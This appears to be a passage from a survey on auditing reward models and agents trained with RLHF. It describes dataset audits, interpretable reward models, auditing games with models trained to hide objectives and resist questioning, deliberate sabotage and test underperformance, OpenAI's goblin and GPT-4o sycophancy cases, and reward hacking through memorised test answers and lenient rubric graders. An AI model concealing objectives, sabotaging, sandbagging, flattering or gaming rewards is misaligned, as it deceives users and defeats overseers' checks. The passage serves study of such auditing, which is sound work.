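For longer replies, researchers can train an agent against a fixed reward model as a test, and read the high-scoring replies it finds before anyone relies on the reward model. The test may miss mistakes that this agent never finds. It also shows only which replies score well, so the researchers would still have to edit the replies or look inside the network to find out why.

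### Testing the comparisons before training

Bhalla and colleagues looked for unwanted lessons in preference comparisons before any training. They studied Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 comparisons. Its preferences come largely from AI judges and rules of thumb, not from human raters.

A sparse autoencoder turns every prompt and reply into a list of features. The software groups features that tend to appear together into broader concepts, such as refusing a request. For each group of similar comparisons, it measures how much more a concept appears in the chosen replies than in the rejected ones. It then subtracts the same difference calculated for the rest of the dataset.

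Suppose that among dangerous requests, 30% of chosen replies and 50% of rejected replies are refusals, a difference of −20 percentage points. In the rest of the data, the figures are 6% and 5%, a difference of +1. The test subtracts the second difference from the first and gives −21 points, a warning that training on this data would make a model refuse dangerous requests less often. The subtraction matters because chosen replies may be longer throughout the dataset, which alone would make many concepts appear in them more often.

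Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on Dolci and measuring how its replies changed. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 when predictions match the results perfectly. R² was 0.9 for concepts measured across the whole dataset and 0.58 for predictions about particular kinds of prompt. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so they had little chance to change the model.

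The most serious finding was that some Dolci comparisons rewarded replies that complied with unsafe requests. After training, the model refused harmful requests less often. Other comparisons taught the model to flatter users who asked about physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from and add web links, almost always made up, to replies on sensitive subjects. All four behaviours increased after training.

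The model learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the results show what a model can learn from the data but don't show what a particular reward model would learn. Reward models built on Gemma and Llama, for example, learned different values from the same comparisons. A developer who has checked the data would still need to examine the reward model and then test the agent trained on it.

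### Removing what the test finds

Once developers know that the agent could learn something unwanted from the data, they can try to prevent it. Bhalla and colleagues first tried this with traits they had added to the data themselves. They rewrote about 5% of the sample answers and 5% of the comparisons so that the preferred behaviour included mentioning goblins, sounding cheerful, avoiding conflict, writing formally or being overconfident. The model learned the traits, and about half of its replies to one set of test questions mentioned goblins.

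They compared four ways of preventing this:

- *Reward shaping* lowers the reward for replies that show the trait.
- *Token filtering* leaves out the words that express the trait during training.
- *Activation steering* adds the trait to the model's internal activity during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.
- *Inoculation prompting* asks for the trait in the training prompt, just as it permitted cheating in the reward-hacking experiments.

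Reward shaping uses a simple formula:

new reward = old reward − λ × trait score

If λ is 2, a cheerful reply with a reward of 2.0 and a trait score of 0.5 gets a new reward of 1.0. A reply with the same original reward but a trait score of 0 stays at 2.0. Some of the incentive remains if λ is too small, while a λ that is too large also lowers the reward too much for replies that are cheerful for good reason.

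The methods substantially reduced the planted traits overall, some more than others. Token filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which depend on the style of a whole reply rather than on a few words that training can skip.

The behaviours that came from Dolci itself were harder to remove than the planted traits. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the fall in made-up links was statistically reliable. The researchers knew exactly what the planted traits were and could create matching replies with and without each one. They didn't have such clean examples of the natural behaviours, which were also hard to separate from other things the model was learning. For instance, filtering out comparisons that involved questionable fan fiction did not solve the problem. An earlier training stage contained a larger set of similar examples, and other comparisons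 may have strengthened what the model had learned from them.

The researchers had similar trouble with formatting. When they tried to reduce one habit, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis as well. Some of the tools detected a general style that included all of these, although people see them as separate choices. Features from sparse autoencoders were more precise but reduced the targeted habit less, perhaps because the autoencoder had split that habit across several features and the researchers had found only some of them.

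### Reward models built to be readable

Developers can also design a reward model to be easier to read. ArmoRM gives each reply 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. A second part of the network sets each score's weight based on the prompt.

Suppose a simpler model of this kind has only two criteria, and a reply scores 2 for correctness and 5 for warmth. For a medical question, the weights might be 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for warmth, which gives a total of 2.3. For a letter of condolence, they might be 0.3 and 0.7, which gives 4.1. A person can see that warmth contributed 3.5 of those 4.1 points and ask whether the weights are sensible.

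The score for each criterion still comes from a neural network. If a reply gets 5 for warmth, nothing shows which words led to that score. Zhang and colleagues point out that training such a model also takes more work, because someone has to rate the replies on every criterion.

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) also object that some of ArmoRM's criteria repeat one another, that its ratings are spread unevenly across datasets, and that its developers did not test how accurate the separate scores were. Laguna and colleagues instead use ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Everything that affects the reward has to pass through these ten scores, so the design is called a concept bottleneck.

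To keep costs down, the system asks only which of two replies is better on a given concept, and chooses the questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most. The concept scores became accurate faster than with random questions. Because GPT-4o answered the questions, a high honesty score means that the reply fits GPT-4o's judgments of honesty.

A fixed list of concepts can also leave out something people care about. If raters like jokes and no concept covers humour, the model may ignore jokes or learn to score funny replies higher for readability. In the second case, the readability score would partly reflect humour, which its label doesn't show.

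Duan and colleagues propose a Bayesian non-negative reward model that learns its own factors instead of using a fixed list. It adds up the factors' contributions, none of which can be negative, so they can't cancel each other out. In an ordinary reward model, a score of 1 could be the sum of +50 for one feature and −49 for another, which makes it hard to say what mattered. The design also pushes most factors towards zero, so that only a few affect any reply's score, and it represents each factor as a range of plausible values to reflect uncertainty about what raters want.

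Scores that never fall below zero can still rank replies, because only the differences between them matter. But the model can't subtract points for an insult, so it has to give the reply fewer points for something else, such as courtesy, which could make the reason for a low score harder to spot. The factors also have no names, so people must interpret them, as they do the features of a sparse autoencoder. Duan and colleagues report that their model reduces over-optimisation and handles unfamiliar data better than strong alternatives.

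### Does readability cost accuracy?

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark that tests how well reward models recognise good replies in six areas, including mathematics and safety. Zhang and colleagues report these overall scores:

| Reward model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, an ordinary reward model | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM, with 19 criteria | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |
| SARM, large | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
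| SARM, medium | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |
| SARM, small | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |

ArmoRM scores 5.3 points lower than Skywork, but its developers also used different training data, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from its readable design. The largest SARM scores 1.8 points higher than Skywork despite being smaller. Most of that lead comes from questions with several equally good answers, where SARM scores 79.6 and Skywork scores 71.7. SARM scores lower on safety, with 91.3 to Skywork's 94.2.

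Zhang and colleagues took the other models' scores from a public leaderboard. To measure properly how readability affects the score, they would have needed to train an ordinary reward model from the same starting model on the same comparisons. When they replaced SARM's trained autoencoder with a layer of the same size that started from random values, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. The readable features therefore helped this design, but the version without them was not an ordinary reward model, because it also lacked half of the original language model's layers.

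Laguna and colleagues found that the model predicted preferences about equally well no matter how the system chose its questions about concepts. But all the versions they compared used the bottleneck, so their results don't settle the question either.

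## Auditing an agent trained on a learned reward

An auditor often has to work backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward that taught it. This can mean tracing a habit to the reward that made it more common. It can also mean establishing a motive, which is why the agent behaves that way now, and so what it will do when circumstances change. Anthropic has tested how well people can establish a motive, using a model in which its own researchers had planted one. OpenAI has twice had to trace an unwanted habit in a product that people were already using.

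### A model with a planted motive

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, an exercise called an auditing game. Unlike in a real investigation, the teams' conclusions could be checked against a known answer.

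The model had learned of 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, all made up for the experiment. One was that they give higher scores to replies that include a country's population in brackets, even where it is irrelevant. A reader who saw such a figure would have little reason to suspect anything.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 so that other researchers could study it. *When are concealment features learned* compares copies of this replica saved after each of its three stages of training:

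1. The model trained on invented documents that described the biases of reward models.
2. It trained on preferences that favoured replies exploiting those biases.
3. It trained to resist questioning about what it was doing.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective in the original game. The teams tested the model's behaviour, examined its internal activity and searched its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), success relied heavily on access to samples of that data, and the team without access failed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) notes that some auditors had not succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

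Only one team lacked the data, so its failure could partly reflect skill or luck. The data was also unusually revealing, because some documents described the biases outright. When a model learns a motive from an ordinary reward, its developer is unlikely to have a document that describes it.

One technique from the game relies on a language model's ability to write any part of a conversation. Anthropic had trained this model to keep its secret when it wrote as the assistant. An auditor can ask it to write the user's next message instead, which may reveal things that the model would hide in its own replies.

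### Repeating the audit with AI auditors

A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Skilled auditors are also too scarce for an experiment with dozens of teams. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that researchers can run on the same game repeatedly, starting fresh each time. It can chat with the model it is auditing, search that model's training data and use interpretability tools.

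On the model with the 52 biases, a single investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data by meaning and examining the network's internals mattered most to success. The investigator might do worse on a new auditing game, because Anthropic developed it on this one.

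AuditBench extends the test to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chats that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, also in two ways, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

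The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran the auditor 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
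| The auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations run by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best results, another language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The auditor often didn't use them, or used them to get responses the model would have given anyway.

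Unlike those three techniques, some tools look inside the network, and these sometimes helped. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder turned up features related to regulation and criticism of government, and with that lead the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16. In another model, which faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder turned up features related to programming competitions. This clue didn't help much because the auditor rarely turned it into the right hypothesis, and instead asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

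The auditor's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had weaker training in secrecy, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example chats and had stronger training in secrecy. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. An agent that learns a habit from a reward also learns from examples of behaviour rather than a description of it, so in that respect the hardest group is the better guide to RLHF.

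These rates could still be too high or too low for real models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually. But some planted behaviours may be too weak for an auditor to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against the language model Qwen3-14B before using them. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than Qwen did. The success rates in the table come from versions built on Llama, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama.

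Auditors do much better when a model doesn't conceal its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to conceal it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of five models, the three saboteurs and two harmless ones. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

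The automated auditor's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but those findings were lost among thousands of others when it wrote its summary and averaged its scores. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. He also knew he was looking for sabotage, which is a big advantage over an open-ended search. Kocher and colleagues report that in a 2025 game with five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, the auditors classified only one model correctly.

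### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into a habit that nobody had deliberately trained into its models. The models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

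The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the first clue to why. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, one of which, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy reply therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies.

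The instruction to be playful explained some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. The investigators suspected the training and, because they worked for the developer, had access to the model's outputs from reinforcement learning. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

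OpenAI does not say what kind of model produced this reward. It could have been a network trained on raters' comparisons or a language model that graded replies against a written description of the personality. OpenAI also does not say whether the investigators used scores saved from training or rescored the old outputs. The case is good evidence about rewards that nobody can understand at a glance, but it may not involve a reward model in the strict sense.

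Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But the reward may still have favoured playful writing in general, and playful replies may have happened to contain more goblins. To test this, the investigators could have replaced "goblin" with a plainer word and scored the same reply again. The reward encouraged goblins in either case, but to repair it without making the model dull, a developer would need to know whether it favoured goblins specifically or playful writing in general.

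The reward applied only when the model used the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also increased in replies without it. OpenAI tracked both kinds of reply during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a much lower level in replies without the personality. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy replies to the others.

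The habit could also pass into later training through the model's old outputs, a route that an audit of the rewards alone would have missed. Developers often use a model's replies as sample answers for further training, and a model trained on replies full of goblins becomes more likely to write them. When the investigators searched the sample answers for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

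OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

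An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, had more serious effects. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's training combines several rewards with different weights, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

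A new reward can reverse the model's incentives without any change to the old one. Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives an honest criticism 2.0 and a flattering reply 1.5, while the reward from user feedback gives them 0.2 and 1.2.

| Weight of main reward | Weight of user feedback | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.64 | 1.44 |
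| 60% | 40% | 1.28 | 1.38 |

At a weight of 20%, user feedback does not change which reply scores highest, but at 40%, training starts to favour flattery. An auditor who studied each reward separately would also need to know the weights to predict this.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval at the expense of good advice would probably do well in them.

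Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impression and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Within days, by Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

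The cause is less certain than in the goblin case. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account, published on 2 May, describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thought each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial on its own. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it could not show which were responsible. Neither account describes an experiment that trained the model with and without the new reward.

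### Running a stored reward again

OpenAI chose the rewards in both cases but did not foresee their effects. The reward meant to give the model a playful personality led it to mention goblins, and the one meant to help OpenAI learn from its users led to flattery. But a developer that has kept a reward model can test a suspicion about it long after training.

An auditor who suspects that a reward model gives replies higher scores for mentioning goblins can collect 1,000 old replies that do, copy each with "goblin" changed to "bug", and score both versions. If the goblin version scores 0.2 higher on average, the word itself raises the score, at least in these replies.

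A reward difference of 0.2 is too small to notice in any single score, but it could make the word "goblin" much more common. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, if β is 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the goblin version by e², or about 7.4. An agent that began by choosing "goblin" over "bug" 1% of the time would end up choosing it about 7% of the time.

A human rater, unlike a frozen reward model, can't repeat a past judgement exactly. An auditor can search thousands of old comparisons for replies that mention goblins, but those comparisons don't show how the rater would have judged the same reply without the goblin. Asking the rater now could reveal what the auditor suspects.

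To recompute a reward from training, the developer has to keep the exact version of the reward model it used, any instructions given to that model, and the weights that combined its score with other rewards. If the developer updated the reward model during training, it needs a copy from each stage. It also needs the agent's outputs from training, because an auditor with only the reward model can write new test replies but may not think of the ones that mattered.

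With the right copies, this method would suit the GPT-4o case well. An auditor could score pairs of replies, one frank and one flattering, with both the old and the new mix of rewards. If only the new mix preferred the flattering replies, the change in rewards would be a likely cause. If both mixes preferred the frank ones, the auditor would have to look for another cause, such as the changes to memory.

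The method can only test a suspicion that someone already has. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because one researcher had happened to notice a few, while the GPT-4o testers sensed a problem but did not identify it as sycophancy. Kocher and colleagues generate suspicions automatically by running a model from before and after training on the same ordinary text and listing the words that training made more likely. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to roughly a third of the biases. The method requires only the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word, not their internal activity. In principle, a check like this could have flagged "goblin" before any user complained.

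Rerunning a reward also can't prove that the agent learned a habit from it. The reward may have scored a behaviour highly that the agent never tried, or the agent may have picked up the habit from its sample answers. The most direct test is to retrain the agent without the suspected reward, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

### From a habit to a motive

OpenAI could remove the goblin reward without knowing why the model wrote about goblins. The model might have been trying to be playful, trying to please its grader, or repeating a phrase that training had strengthened, much as the three imaginary assistants earned the same reward for different reasons. The spread of goblins beyond Nerdy replies best fits a simple habit. A model that used them only to follow the Nerdy instructions would have had little reason to use them elsewhere, and so would a model that had learned that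 the grader rewarded them only in Nerdy replies. But the spread doesn't prove that the goblins were a habit, because a model trying to please its grader could have misjudged which replies earned the reward.

The evidence about GPT-4o is weaker. OpenAI writes that the updated model "aimed to please the user", but people observed only that its replies were too agreeable. A habit of agreeing would produce the same replies in most conversations. The difference between an aim and a habit would matter if the model had to choose between pleasing a user openly and misleading them undetected.

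The model with the 52 biases allows a better test, because its makers know both its habits and the motive they tried to give it. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such a model could describe itself. The researchers trained hundreds of copies of Llama, each with a known behaviour, then trained one small add-on that made every copy describe its own behaviour. The same add-on can be attached to a model whose behaviour is unknown.

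The add-on raised the AI auditor's success rate on AuditBench to 59%, about the same as the best tool in the table. Shenoy and colleagues also attached it to the open replica of Anthropic's model and asked 100 general questions about the model's behaviour. The model's answers described 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without the add-on. But the answers never mentioned the motive that connected the habits, which was to get high scores from reward models.

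The add-on also sometimes causes a model to report behaviours that come from the add-on's own training and that the model doesn't have. An auditor would therefore have to check each of the 16 habits in the model's ordinary replies before relying on it.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, got closer to the motive by asking about one reply at a time. They trained an add-on that switches on only after the replica has written a reply, to review it. The replica never admitted to exploiting a bias without this training, but with it the best version flagged 96.6% of the replies that exploited one and passed 95.3% of those that did not. Ordinary Llama, which had never learned about the made-up biases, flagged only 46.1% of the replies that exploited a bias.

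Some of the reviews also gave a reason. In one, the model wrote that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". This is the motive Anthropic had planted. However, the model had trained on documents that described this preference in reward models, so it could be repeating those documents even if thoughts of reward played no part in the habit itself. The researchers had also told it what kind of problem to look for, which an auditor of a real model may not know.

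Better evidence would come from behaviour that habit can't explain. A model that aimed at high scores would exploit a bias as soon as it learned that the bias existed, even if training had never rewarded it for doing so, while a model that had only learned separate habits would have no reason to. The replica had generalised to one of the 16 behaviours that Shenoy and colleagues uncovered without direct training, but that is a single self-reported example. An auditor could go further by teaching the replica about several new biases and watching whether its replies change to match, which is close to how Højmark and colleagues tested o3. Unlike a search for the source of the goblins, this test would not require access to the original reward.

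## Other sources of reward and what each changes

Auditors would have less to work out if people could read the reward. Developers can replace a learned reward model, or reduce its role, by using an automatic check, written criteria that a language model applies, or a reward model that reasons in words, or by training directly on comparisons. If one of these saves as much human time and also shows what earns reward, developers don't have to choose between faster training and motivations that are easier to explain.

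### Automatic checks

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the automatic checks that DeepSeek relied on for R1. The first version, R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward went to maths answers that matched the known result and to code that passed a set of tests. The format reward went to replies that put the reasoning and the answer in separately marked sections.

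R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 replies per step, so the program graded about 5.3 million replies. A person grading one reply a minute would need about 89,000 hours. People still have to find problems with known answers and write the tests, but the program can then grade any number of replies to each problem. During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

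DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning because Guo and colleagues had observed that agents exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. For tasks like these there is no trade-off, since an automatic check of the answer saves more human time than a reward model does, and anyone can read the check's rules.

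Many tasks have no such check. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, contrasts his two goldfish poems with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. Guo and colleagues say that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. R1-Zero, which was trained only on reasoning, was limited at writing and at answering general questions.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. A person can see why by reading its two rewards, neither of which discouraged this. For R1, DeepSeek added a one-line reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

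A readable rule can still have loopholes. Suppose the tests for a sorting program check that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3 and that 5, 4 becomes 4, 5. A program that only stores those two answers passes the tests but can't sort any other list. The coding models that learned to cheat used tricks like this. Once developers notice such a trick, they can see from the tests why it earned reward, and they can add new tests. With a reward model, they would first have to find out what the model was responding to.

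The reward rule may also explain little about what a model gained from training. A correct final answer earns full reward even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models improved substantially even though their reward signals were spurious.

### From a constitution to rubrics

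In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to bring readable rules to tasks without a right answer. They trained an assistant to be harmless using about ten principles in plain English and no human labels for harm. They argued that the tens of thousands of labels typically used in RLHF reveal little about the aims of training, even when published, because nobody can take in their combined effect.

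In the method's first stage, the model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against a principle, rewrites it, and then trains on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a language model reads pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace the raters' comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supply the comparisons for helpfulness. A reward model learns from both sets, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores.

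A language model interprets the principles, and a second network learns to imitate those interpretations and supplies the reward. That network can learn shortcuts, as it can when it imitates people. Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made, and they had the model write out its reasoning to make its choices easier to follow.

OpenAI removed the second step. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply. The results go straight into the reward:

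total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number, such as one of those probabilities, and each w is its weight. Suppose a refusal gets a helpfulness score of 0.6. The grader assigns a probability of 0.9 to an apology, which has a weight of 0.5, and 0.8 to judgemental language, which has a weight of −1. The total is 0.6 + 0.45 − 0.8, or 0.25. A developer can see that judgemental language lowered the score by 0.8. The 0.6 is still hard to explain because it comes from an ordinary learned reward model.

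On a measure that combines safety and usefulness, the agent trained with rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels. The two were about equally safe, but the agent trained on human labels refused more harmless requests. An agent trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so the rules added little to the combined score. Their clearer advantage is that developers can edit them. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a preference in human data often means collecting new labels.

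Rubrics extend this approach by giving each prompt its own weighted criteria. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the reply earns. If the criteria for a medical answer have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a reply meets the first and the last, its reward is 0.7. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that splitting quality into separate criteria makes evaluation interpretable, and harder to distort than it is with a single overall score.

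### The cost of AI feedback

AI feedback greatly reduces the need for human labels. Anthropic replaced its human harmlessness labels with about ten principles. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand to develop their grader, while Sparrow, an earlier system that also used rules, required more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations.

DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies that another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, had compared. DeepSeek-V3 judged every pair four times, with the replies in random order, so these pairs alone took 264,000 judgements. People taking a minute per judgement would have needed 4,400 hours.

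Some of the human work moves to the grader's instructions, which Mu and colleagues had to write and revise against their 518 examples. They also needed a large grader, since average accuracy on the yes-or-no statements was 44% for the smallest model they tried and 94% for the largest. A good grader uses more computing on every reply, which is partly why, according to Mahmoud and colleagues, weak graders remain a common choice for training on rubrics.

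### Whether the written criterion drives the score

A rubric shows what developers asked the grader to reward, but the grader may reward something else. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The score can be biased toward, for example, long or flattering replies, even if the rubric rewards neither. Training can then raise the score by making replies longer or more flattering instead of better.

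Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured how often this happens. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all more capable than the graders, marked the same replies against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the agent had newly earned credit for and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

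| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, the weak grader therefore gave most of its new credit for criteria that the panel judged the agent had not met. The panel can also be wrong, but a separate medical benchmark supported its judgments. The agent trained with the weak grader scored highest on that benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the agent trained with the strong grader kept improving.

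The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted a reply that met only part of a requirement, credited something the reply only implied, or accepted a statement that was merely on the right topic. A person who read a criterion such as "names the drug and explains the risk" would assume that training rewarded both, but the agent might have learned that naming the drug was enough. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

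The way a rubric numbers its levels can affect the score. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the scales, for example so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and then converted the scores back. The reversal affected every grader tested, even after the researchers accounted for the variation when a grader scores the same reply twice. If only the descriptions mattered, the results would have stayed the same.

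It also matters who combines the criteria, because a grader's marks on the separate criteria may explain little of the overall verdict it gives. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that these marks explained between 10% and 74% of the variation in overall verdicts, depending on the model.

A rubric may also fail to settle which reply is better. If one reply is more complete and the other more concise, the answer depends on how much each quality counts. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the exact results for each criterion and told them not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted. The models still picked one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model's choice stayed the same after the researchers swapped the order of the two replies, it favoured the reply that won on more criteria,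 even though the instructions explicitly banned that rule.

In a similar test, models that reasoned first broke the instructions in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a weight that the rubric leaves out. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol compared real texts under a rubric that gave no trade-offs, it picked a winner without stating the assumption this required in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Developers can avoid this by fixing the weights and having a program add up the marks, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

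Even with fixed weights and a strong grader, a rubric can omit things that matter. In an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that a reply could meet by including something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy or advice to see a doctor. The agent learned to write longer replies with more claims, and their factual accuracy and relevance fell.

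Because the rubrics were legible, anyone who added up their weights before training could have seen that they mostly rewarded including things and hardly ever penalised errors or padding. The same imbalance in a learned reward model would have been much harder to find.

Some newer methods try to close such gaps. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed criteria before reinforcement learning begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the rubric varies during training. This makes exploitation harder, but a reader can no longer tell from the full rubric exactly what reward a reply received.

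Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without another grader. They showed the agent the rubric, collected its replies, and measured how likely it was to write the same replies without seeing the rubric. With the weak grader, this likelihood stopped rising at about the same point in training as the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising.

### Reward models that give reasons

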